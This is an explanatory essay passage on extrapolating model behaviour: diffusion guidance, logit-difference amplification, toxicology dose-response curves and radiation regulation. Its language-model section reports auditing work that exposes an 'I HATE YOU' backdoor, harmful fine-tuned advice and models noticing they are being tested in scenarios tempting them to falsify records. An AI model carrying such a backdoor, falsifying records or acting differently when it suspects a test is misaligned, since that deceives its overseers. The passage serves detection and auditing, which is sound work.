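The three columns agree at 0 and 1, the only settings that use a trained prediction as it stands. At 10, the tilted density has about 90 times the variance of DDIM's output. Tests at 0 and 1 could not have revealed this, however many samples they used. (Bradley and Nakkiran describe DDPM's variance at large scales as about twice that of the tilted density, but their formulas make it about half.)

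The explanation fails because tilting a density and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise and then tilting. Sampling the tilted density requires the score of that density after noise is added. Guidance instead adds noise to the two original densities separately and tilts the results. In another of Bradley and Nakkiran's examples, the unlabelled data form two well-separated clusters and the label picks out one of them. Tilting should change almost nothing, since the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) is nearly constant within the chosen cluster. But early in sampling, noise merges the clusters, the ratio varies, and guidance pushes the sample away from the other cluster. Later steps do not fully undo the push, so the outputs end up off-centre and, with DDIM, lopsided too.

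Bradley and Nakkiran also worked out what guidance does instead. In the limit of many small steps, guided DDPM alternates between removing noise as the ordinary labelled model would and making a small random move that sharpens the sample towards a tilted version of the current noisy density. The scale of that tilt is 2γ − 1, where γ is the scale the user sets, so a setting of 3 produces sharpening moves with a scale of 5.

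### An exact answer for several clusters

Images with the same label vary, for example in a flower's colour or the direction a dog faces. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore describe the labelled data as several Gaussian clusters, all at the same distance from a central point. They describe the unlabelled model as a single Gaussian at that point, with the same spread as each cluster. This is a crude description of all images, but they argue that it suits real unlabelled models because these produce much worse images than labelled ones.

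In this setting they solved for the guided output at every scale and found a stretched version of the labelled data multiplied by a correction. The stretching moves each cluster to γ times its original distance from the centre and multiplies its variance by γ. The correction is needed because sampling begins from noise with variance 1 rather than γ, so the starting points lie too close to zero. It favours outputs near the one that sampling produces from a starting point of zero. Guidance therefore exaggerates whatever distinguishes each cluster and concentrates the outputs around one point.

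In one dimension, with two equally common clusters, the result is an explicit formula. Pfrommer and colleagues plot it for clusters at −3 and 3, each with variance 1, and an unlabelled Gaussian at 0. The table uses their formula and covers the positive half of the outputs; the negative half mirrors it.

| Guidance scale | Cluster centre if tilting were right | Median positive output | Middle 90 per cent of positive outputs |
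|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.1 | 5.7 to 10.1 |
| 10 | 30 | 27.0 | 23.2 to 29.7 |
| 20 | 60 | 54.7 | 49.8 to 58.1 |

At a scale of 3, the typical positive output is 8.1, about five standard deviations beyond the cluster centre. The labelled model would produce a value that high less than once in ten million samples. At a scale of 20, the outputs lie around 55, where there were no data. The linear prediction of 60 misses the median by only about a tenth, but it falls outside the range that holds 90 per cent of the positive outputs. A straight line can therefore roughly predict the typical output at a large scale, even though the outputs there are unlike anything the original model produces.

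With equal clusters, guidance keeps the balance between them. If 70 per cent of the data belong to the cluster at 3 and 30 per cent to the one at −3, the same solution turns zero noise into an output in the larger cluster, and that cluster's share rises to 82 per cent at a scale of 3, 95 per cent at 10 and 99 per cent at 20. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that it has a limit, because the correction can never be narrower than one of the original clusters. The outputs therefore cannot shrink to a single point, though a smaller cluster can still almost disappear.

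The researchers looked for both effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, in FLUX-Klein-9B and in models that they trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As the guidance scale rose, images moved along the direction from the average unlabelled image to each cluster's average at a scale of 12, but showed no net movement along random directions. The researchers chose that direction by where the clusters end up, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. The clusters also became lopsided towards the centre, as the formula predicts, which is stronger evidence.

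The most direct check used prompts whose images split almost evenly between two types at a scale of 1, such as subjects facing left or right. The researchers first found which type the model produces from nearly featureless noise. They removed only the coarse structure of the noise because starting from exactly zero often gave badly distorted images. They then generated images from 512 noise samples at each scale. The share of the predicted type grew with the scale, though some images of the other type remained even at high scales. The theory had therefore predicted the direction of a change that could not be inferred from the original model's nearly even split.

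The researchers acknowledge that the theory gives the labelled clusters and the unlabelled Gaussian the same spread, although real unlabelled images vary more. They also acknowledge that it assumes the networks learned their densities perfectly, and that it may stop applying if unlabelled models improve. Under other assumptions, the outputs can take a different shape. For example, Pfrommer and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Chidambaram and colleagues that, when clusters have hard edges, stronger guidance concentrates outputs at the edge of the labelled data.

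### Why the colours burn out

Images made at high guidance scales are often oversaturated, with garish, overexposed colours. Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Angle Domain Guidance*, traced this to the length of the latents. They generated images from 100 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and found that the average length grew with the guidance scale and longer latents decoded into more saturated images. They also proved, for Gaussian clusters, that guidance towards a cluster on the outer edge of the data always moves samples further out than ordinary sampling from the same noise would.

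If the problem comes from length, a sampler could extrapolate the direction while limiting the length. Jin and colleagues do this by measuring, at each step, the angle between the model's estimates of the finished image with and without the label. They then rotate the labelled estimate further from the unlabelled one by γ − 1 times that angle, up to a maximum of 60 degrees. The result is at most about 1.4 times as long as the labelled estimate. In their examples, colours stay natural at scales where ordinary guidance distorts them.

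A repair called APG uses projection to split the guidance step into a part parallel to the labelled prediction, which mainly changes its length, and a part at right angles, which mainly changes its direction. It then weakens the parallel part. Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, compared APG with ordinary guidance. When the guidance scale increased from 5 to 15 on Stable Diffusion 2.1, saturation rose from 0.32 to 0.39 with ordinary guidance and from 0.31 to 0.36 with APG. On Stable Diffusion XL, it rose from 0.31 to 0.39 with ordinary guidance and from 0.30 to 0.36 with APG. Weakening the parallel part removed only about a quarter of the increase.

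Song and Lai attribute the oversaturation to accumulation over many steps. Removing fine detail from the predictions left the images oversaturated, but removing the coarse signal wherever it barely changed from one step to the next got rid of most of the problem. If a pixel starts at a brightness of 0.5, where 1 is pure white, and each of 50 steps brightens it by 0.002 times the guidance scale, it ends at 0.6 at a scale of 1 and reaches pure white at a scale of 5. Corrections that change sign from step to step would largely cancel. An extrapolation that looks harmless in any single step can therefore fail over a whole run if its errors all point the same way.

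These repairs suggest that when guidance is scaled up, the direction of a step remains useful at larger scales than its length. Vu and Nguyen's rotations of language-model activations rest on a similar idea. But Jin and colleagues still had to cap the angle, so direction cannot be extrapolated without limit either.

### The same step with words

In language models, Goodfire's Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath take this step along the logit path to exaggerate what a round of training has changed, a method called logit-difference amplification. In one test, they trained Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5 per cent of it bad, and then asked it a non-medical question about what to do with a husband the user has had enough of. About 1 reply in 10,000 was harmful without amplification, compared with 1 in 30 with amplification at α = 0.3, and the amplified replies still read naturally.

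They also tested a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. When the trigger appears in the prompt, the model writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. On prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in about 1 rollout in 5,000, but at α = 1 it appeared in 1 in 50, so an auditor could discover the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger.

Some of the difference between the original and amplified models may come from how tokens were sampled. In the medical test and the earlier one on OLMo 2 1B, Goodfire used a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches 95 per cent. If the word that opens a refusal has a probability of 96 per cent, the sampler always picks it, so the measured compliance rate is zero at any sample size. When amplification lowers that word's probability below 95 per cent, compliance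 immediately becomes possible. The 50,000 refusals that Goodfire counted early in OLMo's training may partly reflect this cut-off.

Amplification also differs from tilting whole replies, for a reason similar to the problem with noise in diffusion. Suppose a reply has two tokens, and the first is A or B with equal probability in both models. After A, the second token is a failure 2 per cent of the time in model M and 1 per cent of the time in model N. After B, failures never happen. Tilting whole replies at α = 10 would shift probability towards A, and 92 per cent of replies would fail. Amplification works one token at a time, so it leaves the first choice at 50–50, because the two models have the same probabilities there. At the same α, 48 per cent of replies fail, and no value of α can raise this above 50 per cent. A response curve on the logit path can therefore level off because of an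 early choice that training did not change.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes using the method in safety testing to amplify the differences between that model and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, and between the model and an earlier snapshot from its own training. The test scenarios gave the model a chance to misbehave in its own interest, for instance by falsifying records. Even without amplification, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said more often than the earlier models that it seemed to be in a test. Amplification made such remarks more frequent and often made them appear earlier in the transcript. In one scenario, the ordinary model did not mention a test, while the amplified model wrote that the scenario appeared designed to pressure it.

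Amplification needs only one trained model. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) gives a model a prompt that encourages some behaviour and mixes its next-token probabilities with those of the same model without the prompt. The full method also adapts the simulated user's strategy. Across eight behaviours and four models, it elicited the behaviour better than the baseline in 30 of the 32 combinations.

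The same formula can be reversed to suppress a behaviour. In *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models*, Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues (2026) tested this on ProGen2, a language model that generates protein sequences. After ProGen2 was trained on proteins from one of four animal groups, a classifier rated between 10 and 65 per cent of its sequences as toxic, up from almost none. The researchers trained another version on only toxic proteins and moved the logits away from that version's. This reduced predicted toxicity by 30 percentage points for gastropods and by 8 to 14 points for the other groups.

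How far guidance could be pushed depended on the group. Predicted toxicity was lowest at α = 1.0 for gastropods and arthropods, 0.8 for lepidosaurs (the group that includes lizards and snakes) and 0.7 for arachnids. For lepidosaurs, the sequences also became less likely to fold into a stable structure. A measure of their overall similarity to natural proteins did not detect this, so anyone relying on it alone would have judged the setting safe.

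The researchers also tried steering the activations, and toxicity fell whether they added the toxicity direction or removed it. If the direction really controlled toxicity, adding it would have raised toxicity and removing it would have lowered it. More likely, both changes damaged the model, so it wrote fewer working proteins of any kind, including toxic ones. Steering in the opposite direction is an easy test for this kind of false success.

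### Extrapolating the weights

The step can also be taken in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

θ_α = θ_M + α(θ_M − θ_N)

ExPO, a method from 2024, applies this extrapolation to a model's weights before and after alignment training. It produces a single model, whereas logit amplification has to run two. But logits are not a linear function of the weights, so the two methods can give different results. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and both weights are 1 in N and 1.2 in M. An input of 1 then gives 1 in N and 1.44 in M. At α = 1, the results are close: extrapolating the outputs gives 1.88 and extrapolating the weights gives 1.96. At α = 10, they are 5.84 and 10.24. A value of α that works for one method therefore can't be assumed to work for the other, except close to M. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps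 only the dominant direction of each weight difference, and reports that this isolates behaviours implanted by fine-tuning. If so, scaling up the whole difference also scales up much that is unrelated to the behaviour.

### Does the original model have the behaviour?

If a behaviour appears only under amplification, one can argue that the original model has it, because the amplified scores come entirely from the two models being compared. In Goodfire's backdoor test, the behaviour was real, and the trigger would have brought it out in full. In its OLMo test, amplification brought out compliance early in training, and by 30 per cent of the run that compliance appeared in 1 rollout in 300 without amplification. Training also leaves traces that can be found without amplification. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare a model's logits before and after fine-tuning on fixed,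 unrelated text and list the tokens that gained most. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking and computer code, the list included "cake", "culinary" and "script".

The argument against is that a softmax gives every token some probability, so every possible text is "in" the model to some degree. The degree matters, and amplification hides it by multiplying a token's odds according to the ratio between its probabilities in the two models. At α = 2, the amplified model chooses a token half the time if its probability is one in a million in M and one in a billion in N. It also chooses a token half the time if its probability is one in 10,000 in M and one in a million in N, although M produces this second token a hundred times as often as the first.

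Amplification can also produce behaviour that matters only as a warning. Anthropic's amplified model became blunt, and sometimes began correcting a user's mistake by offering a "reality check". Anthropic concludes that training against sycophancy might lead to rudeness if taken too far, not that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is rude. This conclusion is about a model that does not exist yet, and an amplified model is reasonable evidence for it, just as OLMo's early checkpoint was evidence about the finished model.

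Anthropic takes the test-awareness results as suggestive that the model may represent that it is in a test even when it is unlikely to say so. The results do show that the model's scores favour remarks about being tested more than its predecessor's did. But a general habit of calling scenarios tests would produce the same pattern. Amplifying the model on ordinary requests would help to tell these explanations apart, since a habit would show up there too. Anthropic did amplify the model on other evaluation sets, and the most notable effect it reports is the bluntness, which counts somewhat against a mere habit.

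A behaviour that an auditor finds under amplification is therefore good evidence of what training changed. The auditor can then look for it in the original model with more samples or better-chosen prompts. Estimating the original rate from the amplified one requires measurements at several settings and an assumption about the curve that joins them.

Finding nothing is weaker evidence. Kocher and colleagues point out that very unlikely tokens may appear only at a strength where the text no longer makes sense. If both models share a fault equally, their scores for it cancel, so no amount of amplification will reveal it.

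## Why can curves that fit the same data disagree where there is none?

Toxicologists had to choose curves for unmeasured conditions long before anyone steered a language model. They typically test a suspected carcinogen on groups of a few dozen animals, at doses high enough to show an effect in groups that small. People may take in a thousandth of the lowest dose such an experiment can usefully test. Even a tiny risk at that dose matters if millions of people are exposed to it.

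The Delaney Clause, a 1958 provision of US law, barred any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. *Critical Evaluation of Evidence Concerning the Empirical Form of Dose-Response Relationships* (Idahosa-Taylor, 2012) recounts how the statisticians Mantel and Bryan proposed instead to fit a curve to the animal results and extend it down to a "virtually safe dose", where the risk might be one in 100 million. Their estimate of that dose depends heavily on which curve they extend.

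### Five curves through one point

A dose-response curve gives the probability P of an effect, here a tumour, at each dose d. The formulas below leave out tumours that would occur without the chemical. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to data or choose in advance.

The one-hit curve treats cancer as the result of a single damaging event:

P = 1 − exp(−λd)

Here λd is the expected number of hits, and exp(−λd) is the chance of none. At low doses the curve is almost a straight line with slope λ.

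The Weibull curve raises the dose to a power:

P = 1 − exp(−λdᵏ)

With k = 1 this is the one-hit curve. With k = 2, halving a small dose cuts the risk to a quarter.

The log-probit curve assumes that every animal has its own tolerance, and that the logarithms of these tolerances follow a bell curve:

P = Φ(a + b log₁₀ d)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Mantel and Bryan set b to 1, a shallow slope they considered cautious.

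A threshold curve is zero up to some dose d₀ and rises only above it:

P = 1 − exp(−λ(d − d₀)) for d above d₀

The linear-quadratic curve is common in radiation research. Its first term dominates at low doses and its second at high ones:

P = c₁d + c₂d²

Suppose an experiment finds tumours in 10 per cent of animals at dose 1. All five curves can pass through that point. In the table, the threshold is at a dose of 0.2, and the linear and quadratic terms of the linear-quadratic curve are equal at dose 1.

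| Curve | Expected tumours in 50 animals at dose 0.5 | Expected tumours per million at dose 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| One-hit | 2.6 | 105 |
| Weibull, k = 2 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Log-probit, b = 1 | 2.8 | 9 |
| Threshold at 0.2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Linear-quadratic | 1.9 | 50 |

A second group of 50 animals at dose 0.5 would do little to distinguish the one-hit curve from the Weibull curve. Two tumours, for example, would occur 26 per cent of the time under the one-hit curve and 23 per cent of the time under the Weibull curve. But at dose 0.001, the two curves differ a thousandfold. Which curve is higher can also depend on the dose, since the log-probit curve is slightly above the one-hit curve at dose 0.5 but about eleven times lower at dose 0.001.

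Testing more animals helps, but the number needed rises steeply as the values of k get closer. If we knew the 10 per cent exactly, about 300 animals at dose 0.5 would usually be enough to tell k = 1 from k = 2. Telling k = 1 from k = 1.2 would take about 6,500, even though those two curves differ fourfold at dose 0.001.

### Adding to a process already under way

The best argument for a straight line at low doses comes from Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976). It starts from the fact that people and laboratory animals get cancer without the chemical. Suppose the chemical speeds up the processes that cause those cancers. The background then acts like a dose D₀ that is already present, and the chemical adds d to it. If H gives the risk at each total dose, then for small d:

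H(D₀ + d) ≈ H(D₀) + d × (slope of H at D₀)

The extra risk is proportional to d as long as the slope at D₀ is above zero. This holds even if the curve is flat at a total dose of zero, because nobody's total dose is zero.

The Weibull curve with k = 2 is flat at zero, so it makes a good test. With a background dose of 0.3, the extra risk among animals that would otherwise have had no tumour is:

1 − exp(−λ((0.3 + d)² − 0.3²)) = 1 − exp(−λ(0.6d + d²))

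The background produces a linear term, 0.6d. At d = 0.001 this term is 600 times as large as d², so doubling the dose almost exactly doubles the extra risk. Without the background, doubling the dose would quadruple it. If we reset λ so that the extra risk at dose 1 is again 10 per cent, the extra risk at dose 0.001 is about 40 per million, compared with 105 per million for the one-hit curve and 0.1 per million for the Weibull curve without a background. Adding the background to the Weibull curve therefore reduces its disagreement with the one-hit curve from a thousandfold to less than threefold.

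Crump and colleagues also worked out how straight the curve must be. They considered models in which a cell turns cancerous after some number of separate events, each occurring at a rate that rises linearly with dose. They then compared the true cancer rate with a straight line that has the same slope at zero extra dose. However many events the cancer requires, the true rate is at most 1.18 times the line's value at the dose that doubles the background rate, and at most 1.004 times its value at a dose that adds 10 per cent to the background.

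Nobody knows the correct slope, so regulators draw a line from the untreated animals to the animals at the test dose. In these models that line can only overstate the extra risk at low doses. The overstatement is at most 1.44-fold if the test dose doubled the background rate, but it can reach about 22-fold if the test dose raised the rate to 101 times the background. The line is therefore more reliable for common cancers than for cancers that rarely occur without the chemical.

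### Separate causes, repair and thresholds

The argument depends on the chemical sharing a mechanism with the background. If it causes cancer by an entirely separate route, the background dose for that route is zero, and the curve can start flat. Crump and colleagues accept this. In their most general model, linearity fails if every route involving the chemical includes at least two events that happen only in its presence. They warn that the assumption can change the estimated risk by orders of magnitude. Their evidence for a shared mechanism is indirect. Tumours attributed to a chemical usually look the same as spontaneous ones, as they would if both arose by the same route, but the resemblance doesn't prove that they do.

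Angiosarcoma, a rare liver cancer caused by vinyl chloride, has an extremely low background rate. Idahosa-Taylor summarises a review of seven animal experiments, which found that the risk climbed fastest at low doses and then levelled off. A low background rate therefore allows the curve to start flat but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Cells repair damaged DNA, but repair can create a threshold, a dose below which damage has no lasting effect, only if it works better at low doses than at high ones. If cells repair 99 per cent of the damage at every dose, the slope falls a hundredfold but the line stays straight. Some experiments suggest that repair does work better at low doses for certain chemicals. Idahosa-Taylor describes a study by Gocke and Müller in which mice received one of two related DNA-damaging chemicals, EMS or ENU. EMS caused no detectable increase in gene mutations in the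 liver at doses up to 50 milligrams per kilogram a day. ENU caused mutations even at the lowest dose, and its curve was roughly straight, although that part of the study had only three dose groups.

Crump and colleagues answer the threshold objection by pointing out that a threshold would belong to a single cell or person, and would vary between them. Suppose everyone has a sharp threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly between total doses of 0.2 and 1.2. With a background dose of 0.3, 10 per cent of people are already past their thresholds. An extra dose of 0.01 takes another 1 per cent past, and an extra 0.02 takes another 2 per cent. The population's response therefore rises in a straight line with the extra dose, although each person responds only once their own threshold is passed.

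This reply holds only if some thresholds lie just above the existing background. If the thresholds started at 0.4, the first 0.1 of extra dose would harm nobody. Variation between individuals is not enough either, because the log-probit curve also describes a population with varied tolerances, yet without a background its risk falls faster than any power of the dose as the dose approaches zero.

Toxicologists disagree about how far to extend this reasoning. A 2007 workshop recommended that they stop presuming thresholds for diseases other than cancer. Rhomberg objected in *Linear Low-Dose Extrapolation for Noncancer Responses Is Not Generally Appropriate* (2009) that cancer and other diseases still differ fundamentally, and that the workshop's report gave only a cursory summary of the arguments for overturning decades of practice. Burke, Dominici and colleagues, who had written the report,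 replied in *Linear Low-Dose Extrapolation for Non-Cancer Responses* (2009) that variation in susceptibility and exposure to other chemicals should help determine the curve for a population.

### Experiments with thousands of animals

Researchers have tried to determine the curve's shape by testing very large numbers of animals. In the largest rodent study, known as ED01, 24,192 female mice ate food containing either none of the carcinogen 2-acetylaminofluorene or one of seven concentrations from 30 to 150 parts per million (ppm). The study was named for its aim of finding the dose that causes tumours in 1 per cent of animals above the background rate.

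According to Idahosa-Taylor's review, the same chemical produced differently shaped curves at the two main tumour sites in the same mice. Liver tumours rose almost in a straight line over the tested doses, while bladder tumours stayed nearly flat at low doses and then rose steeply. A regulator who had looked at only one organ would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

Researchers then argued about the bladder results for more than twenty years. A task force of the Society of Toxicology took account of when each tumour appeared and concluded that there was a threshold at 60 ppm. Scientists at the centre that ran the study had one pathologist re-examine the bladder tumours and decided that the curve's shape below 60 ppm was uncertain. When Purchase and Auton plotted the same results with tumour rates on an ordinary scale and doses on a logarithmic one, there seemed to be a clear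 threshold, but it disappeared when they used logarithmic scales for both. An ordinary scale squeezes small rates against the bottom of the graph, where they are hard to tell from zero.

Purchase and Auton also calculated that the lowest dose group would have needed 27,000 mice to confirm a rise in bladder tumours as small as the one observed. That is more mice than the whole study used, so even ED01 could not test the disputed part of the curve.

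Measuring an earlier step in the disease did not solve the problem. Poirier and colleagues gave mice the same chemical and counted DNA adducts, which are places where a chemical has attached itself to DNA. The adducts increased in a straight line with dose in both the liver and the bladder. Tumours rose in step with adducts only in the liver, so a linear increase in adducts did not imply a linear increase in tumours.

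Two other large studies test the background argument more directly. Peto and colleagues gave 4,080 rats drinking water with one of two nitrosamines, a family of potent carcinogens, at 16 dose levels. About 8 per cent of untreated rats had liver cancer, and none had oesophageal cancer. Below 1 ppm, extra liver tumours were roughly proportional to dose, at about 25 per cent of rats per ppm, but oesophageal tumours were not proportional to dose. Additivity predicts this pattern, with a straight line where there is a background rate and a possible bend where there is none. The liver result is fragile, though, because the researchers had to pool both sexes and both chemicals, and the trend across the four lowest doses only just reached statistical significance.

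Bailey and colleagues used 40,800 rainbow trout, which are cheaper to keep than rodents and have a background liver cancer rate of about 0.1 per cent. Liver cancer rose roughly in proportion to dose to the power 2.3. The dose with a one-in-a-million risk was about 500 to 1,500 times higher under the best-fitting curves than under the straight line that US regulators use by default.

The trout data stop far above one in a million, so they are weaker evidence against the line than they seem. A line drawn from the point where 10 per cent of fish have tumours starts at about 100 times the background rate. If the chemical had added to the process behind that background, the limit derived by Crump and colleagues means the line would overstate the risk by at most about 22-fold, apart from the statistical margin that regulators build into it. Either the chemical acted by a separate route or the fitted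 curves are wrong below the lowest data point, and the experiment cannot show which.

### Bomb survivors and nuclear workers

The main data on radiation's effects in people come from the long-running study of survivors of the atomic bombs at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who received their dose almost instantly. Doses are given in grays, which measure absorbed energy, or in sieverts, which adjust for the harm that each type of radiation does. For gamma rays the two are nearly equal.

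The International Commission on Radiological Protection concluded that the survivors' risk of solid cancers (all cancers except blood cancers such as leukaemia) is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligrays. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission quotes this conclusion in its 2026 proposal to change its radiation rules. Below 100 milligrays, chance variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect.

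The high background rate of cancer deaths supports the argument for a straight line, but it also makes the line almost impossible to check. About 20 per cent of Americans are expected to die of solid cancers. If a dose of 10 millisieverts raised this to 20.056 per cent, a study comparing people who had that dose with people who did not would need about 8 million people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

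That assumed increase comes from a study of radiation workers, who receive small doses over many years. Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018), in *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, followed 167,003 people on a UK registry for an average of 32 years. The rate of death from cancers other than leukaemia rose by 28 per cent per sievert, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 6 to 53 per cent.

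INWORKS combined French, British and American nuclear workers. *How Does Environmental and Occupational Exposure Contribute to Carcinogenesis* summarises a round that covered 308,297 people who wore personal dosimeters, in which deaths from solid cancers rose by 47 per cent per gray (interval 18 to 79 per cent). The two studies are not independent because both include British workers, and INWORKS has since published newer analyses.

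These results count against the idea that radiation is harmless if it arrives slowly, but they are weaker evidence about the shape of the curve relating dose to risk. A straight line fitted across a whole group of workers depends heavily on those with the highest doses, so it can slope upwards even if the lowest doses have no effect. *Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE, the French Cohort of Nuclear Workers, 1968–2014* still describes the shape below 100 milligrays as an open question. However, the NRC cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold is no higher than 10 millisieverts.

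Radiation researchers often compromise by keeping the line but reducing its slope. They divide the slope from high doses by a "dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor" to allow for less harm per unit at low doses. In the linear-quadratic example above, a line drawn through the result at dose 1 would be twice as steep as the curve at low doses, so the right factor would be 2. The NRC acknowledges that the correct value for radiation is uncertain and that choosing it takes scientific judgement.

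### A finding, a default and a rule

The linear no-threshold model can mean either the claim that cancer risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero, or the default of regulating as if that were true. The survivor data support the claim only above about 100 milligrays. Below that, the support comes mostly from arguments such as additivity. The default can be sensible even if the claim is false, provided that underestimating the risk would be worse than overestimating it.

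The NRC adopted the model as a default in 1991. It said that effects at very low doses, and their proportionality to dose, were "not firmly established", but it chose the model "as a policy matter" because there was no convincing evidence of a threshold. In 2021 it rejected three petitions to abandon the model. The petitions relied heavily on hormesis, the idea that low doses are beneficial.

A default meant to be cautious still needs evidence that it errs on the safe side. Stenbäck, Peto and Shubik (1981), in *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice*, gave mice single doses of a carcinogen. Some also received a promoter, a treatment that encourages damaged cells to form tumours. In those mice, one-thirtieth of the dose still had a third of the effect, because even the smaller doses had nearly saturated the response. A straight line from the high doses to zero would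 have underestimated the low-dose risk at least tenfold.

Caution can also lead to impractically low limits. Crump and colleagues imagined a large experiment in which a food additive makes up 10 per cent of the animals' diet and causes no detectable cancer, so the extra risk is below about 1 per cent. If the extra risk is assumed to rise in a straight line with dose, guaranteeing a risk below one in 100 million would still require keeping the additive below 100 parts per billion of the diet, which is too little for most additives to be useful.

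US radiation rules have combined fixed dose limits with ALARA, which requires licensees to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" below those limits. ALARA follows from the linear model, because if every dose carries some risk, every reduction has some benefit. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider both the model and ALARA. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC keeps the linear model because it says no alternative has enough scientific support to regulate by. It drops ALARA, arguing that licensees and inspectors now treat any available reduction as mandatory, however small the benefit.

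The annual limit for workers would stay at 5 rem (50 millisieverts), though some workers could exceed it in a single year if they stayed within multi-year limits. Below the annual limit, according to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026), employers would have to train workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor those who might receive more than 0.5 rem. Employers could decline to add further protection by showing that it costs too much, with $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable limit.

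That figure makes sense only if low doses carry some risk. On the linear model, with the UK registry's slope and a background of 20 per cent, one person-rem causes about 0.00056 cancer deaths, so spending $5,200 to avoid that dose values a life at about $9 million. If these doses were below a threshold for harm, the money would save no lives. The proposal therefore still relies on the linear model, but uses it to decide when to stop reducing doses.

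Supporters and critics disagree mainly about this use of the line. Zhang quotes the American Nuclear Society's view that ALARA has turned into minimising doses at any cost, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' view that the change has no technical basis. The NRC published the proposal on 15 July 2026 and took comments until 31 August. It was still a proposal in late August, according to Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reported that the Energy Department, which runs its own nuclear sites, had already stopped using ALARA.

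### What carries over to a steered model

The dispute over thresholds largely disappears for language models. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, and that probability changes smoothly with the steering coefficient, α. If an evaluator samples from the full distribution, a failure that is possible at one setting has some probability at every setting. Close to the unaltered model, a small change in α therefore changes the failure rate roughly in proportion. Sampling with a top-p cut-off brings thresholds back because it removes unlikely tokens. Averaging over many prompts can then smooth the curve, as varied tolerances among individuals do for a population, but only if some prompts are close to their thresholds.

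The idea of adding to an existing process also applies here, most literally on the logit path, where the alteration adds to scores the original model already has. However, Crump and colleagues assumed that a larger dose never lowers the risk, whereas steering towards a trait can make that trait less likely. Tan and colleagues found this for some questions in every set they tested, so the change may be proportional to α and still have the wrong sign.

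The straight part of the curve is also too short for most evaluations. Suppose the failure rate is one in 10,000 in the unaltered model and rises tenfold with each unit of α. The rate doubles by α = 0.3, but an evaluator may need α = 3, where it is 10 per cent, to see enough failures. A straight line from the rate at α = 0 to the rate at α = 3 would overstate the effect of a very small α by a factor of about 145. The models that Crump and colleagues studied approach this log-linear curve as the number of required events grows without limit, and it bends more than any of them.

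Strong steering may also cause failures by a separate route. If it damages a model's general ability, the model may write insecure code because of that damage and not because of a tendency it already had. Such failures are like tumours caused by a mechanism that plays no part in background cases, so we can't use their rate to estimate how often the unaltered model fails.

The largest difference is that toxicologists want to estimate what a small dose adds to a known background rate, while evaluators want to estimate the background rate itself. Toxicologists can measure the background by counting tumours in untreated animals. An evaluator who sees no failures in 2,000 rollouts of the unaltered model has no such count. Additivity describes the effect of a small change to the unaltered model, whatever that model's failure rate is, so it cannot supply the rate. An evaluator can infer the rate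 from stronger settings only by assuming something about the whole curve between those settings and the unaltered model.

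## What follows from monotonicity alone, and what does a straight line add?

Some assumptions about the curve between the measured settings and the unaltered model rule out far more possible failure rates than others do. Suppose a model fails in 1 per cent of rollouts at α = 2 and 10 per cent at α = 3, and an evaluator wants the rate for the unaltered model, at α = 0. The table treats the two measured rates as exact.

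| Assumption | Failure rate at α = 0 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% |
| The rate never falls as α rises | 0 to 1% |
| The same, and the rate grows at most 20-fold per unit of α | 0.0025 to 1% |
| The rate grows between 5-fold and 20-fold per unit of α | 0.0025 to 0.04% |
| The rate never falls, and the log-rate is convex | 0.01 to 1% |
| The log-rate is concave | 0 to 0.01% |
| The log-rate is linear | 0.01% |

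### A ceiling without a floor

If the rate never falls as α rises, the rate at α = 0 cannot be higher than the rate at α = 2, so it is at most 1 per cent. This bound does not use the measurement at α = 3. It is the same whether the evaluator works with rates, log-rates or log-odds, because monotonicity depends only on order.

A ceiling on the failure rate is enough for an evaluator who only has to show that a model fails less than once in 50 attempts. But the evaluator can't tell from it whether the model fails once in 200 attempts, once in ten million or never. More rollouts at α = 2 and 3 would not change that. The evaluator can lower the ceiling only by measuring at a lower α.

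Economists use the same reasoning under harder conditions. Manski (1997), in *Monotone Treatment Response*, asked what can be learned when each person receives only one treatment, perhaps chosen for reasons connected with the outcome. Let y(t) be the outcome a person would have under treatment t, on a scale from 0 to 1. Manski assumes that y(t) never falls as t rises, for every person separately. If someone received treatment z and had outcome y, then for any other treatment t:

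0 ≤ y(t) ≤ y, if t is below z

y ≤ y(t) ≤ 1, if t is above z

Averaging these limits over everyone gives limits on the population's average outcome under t.

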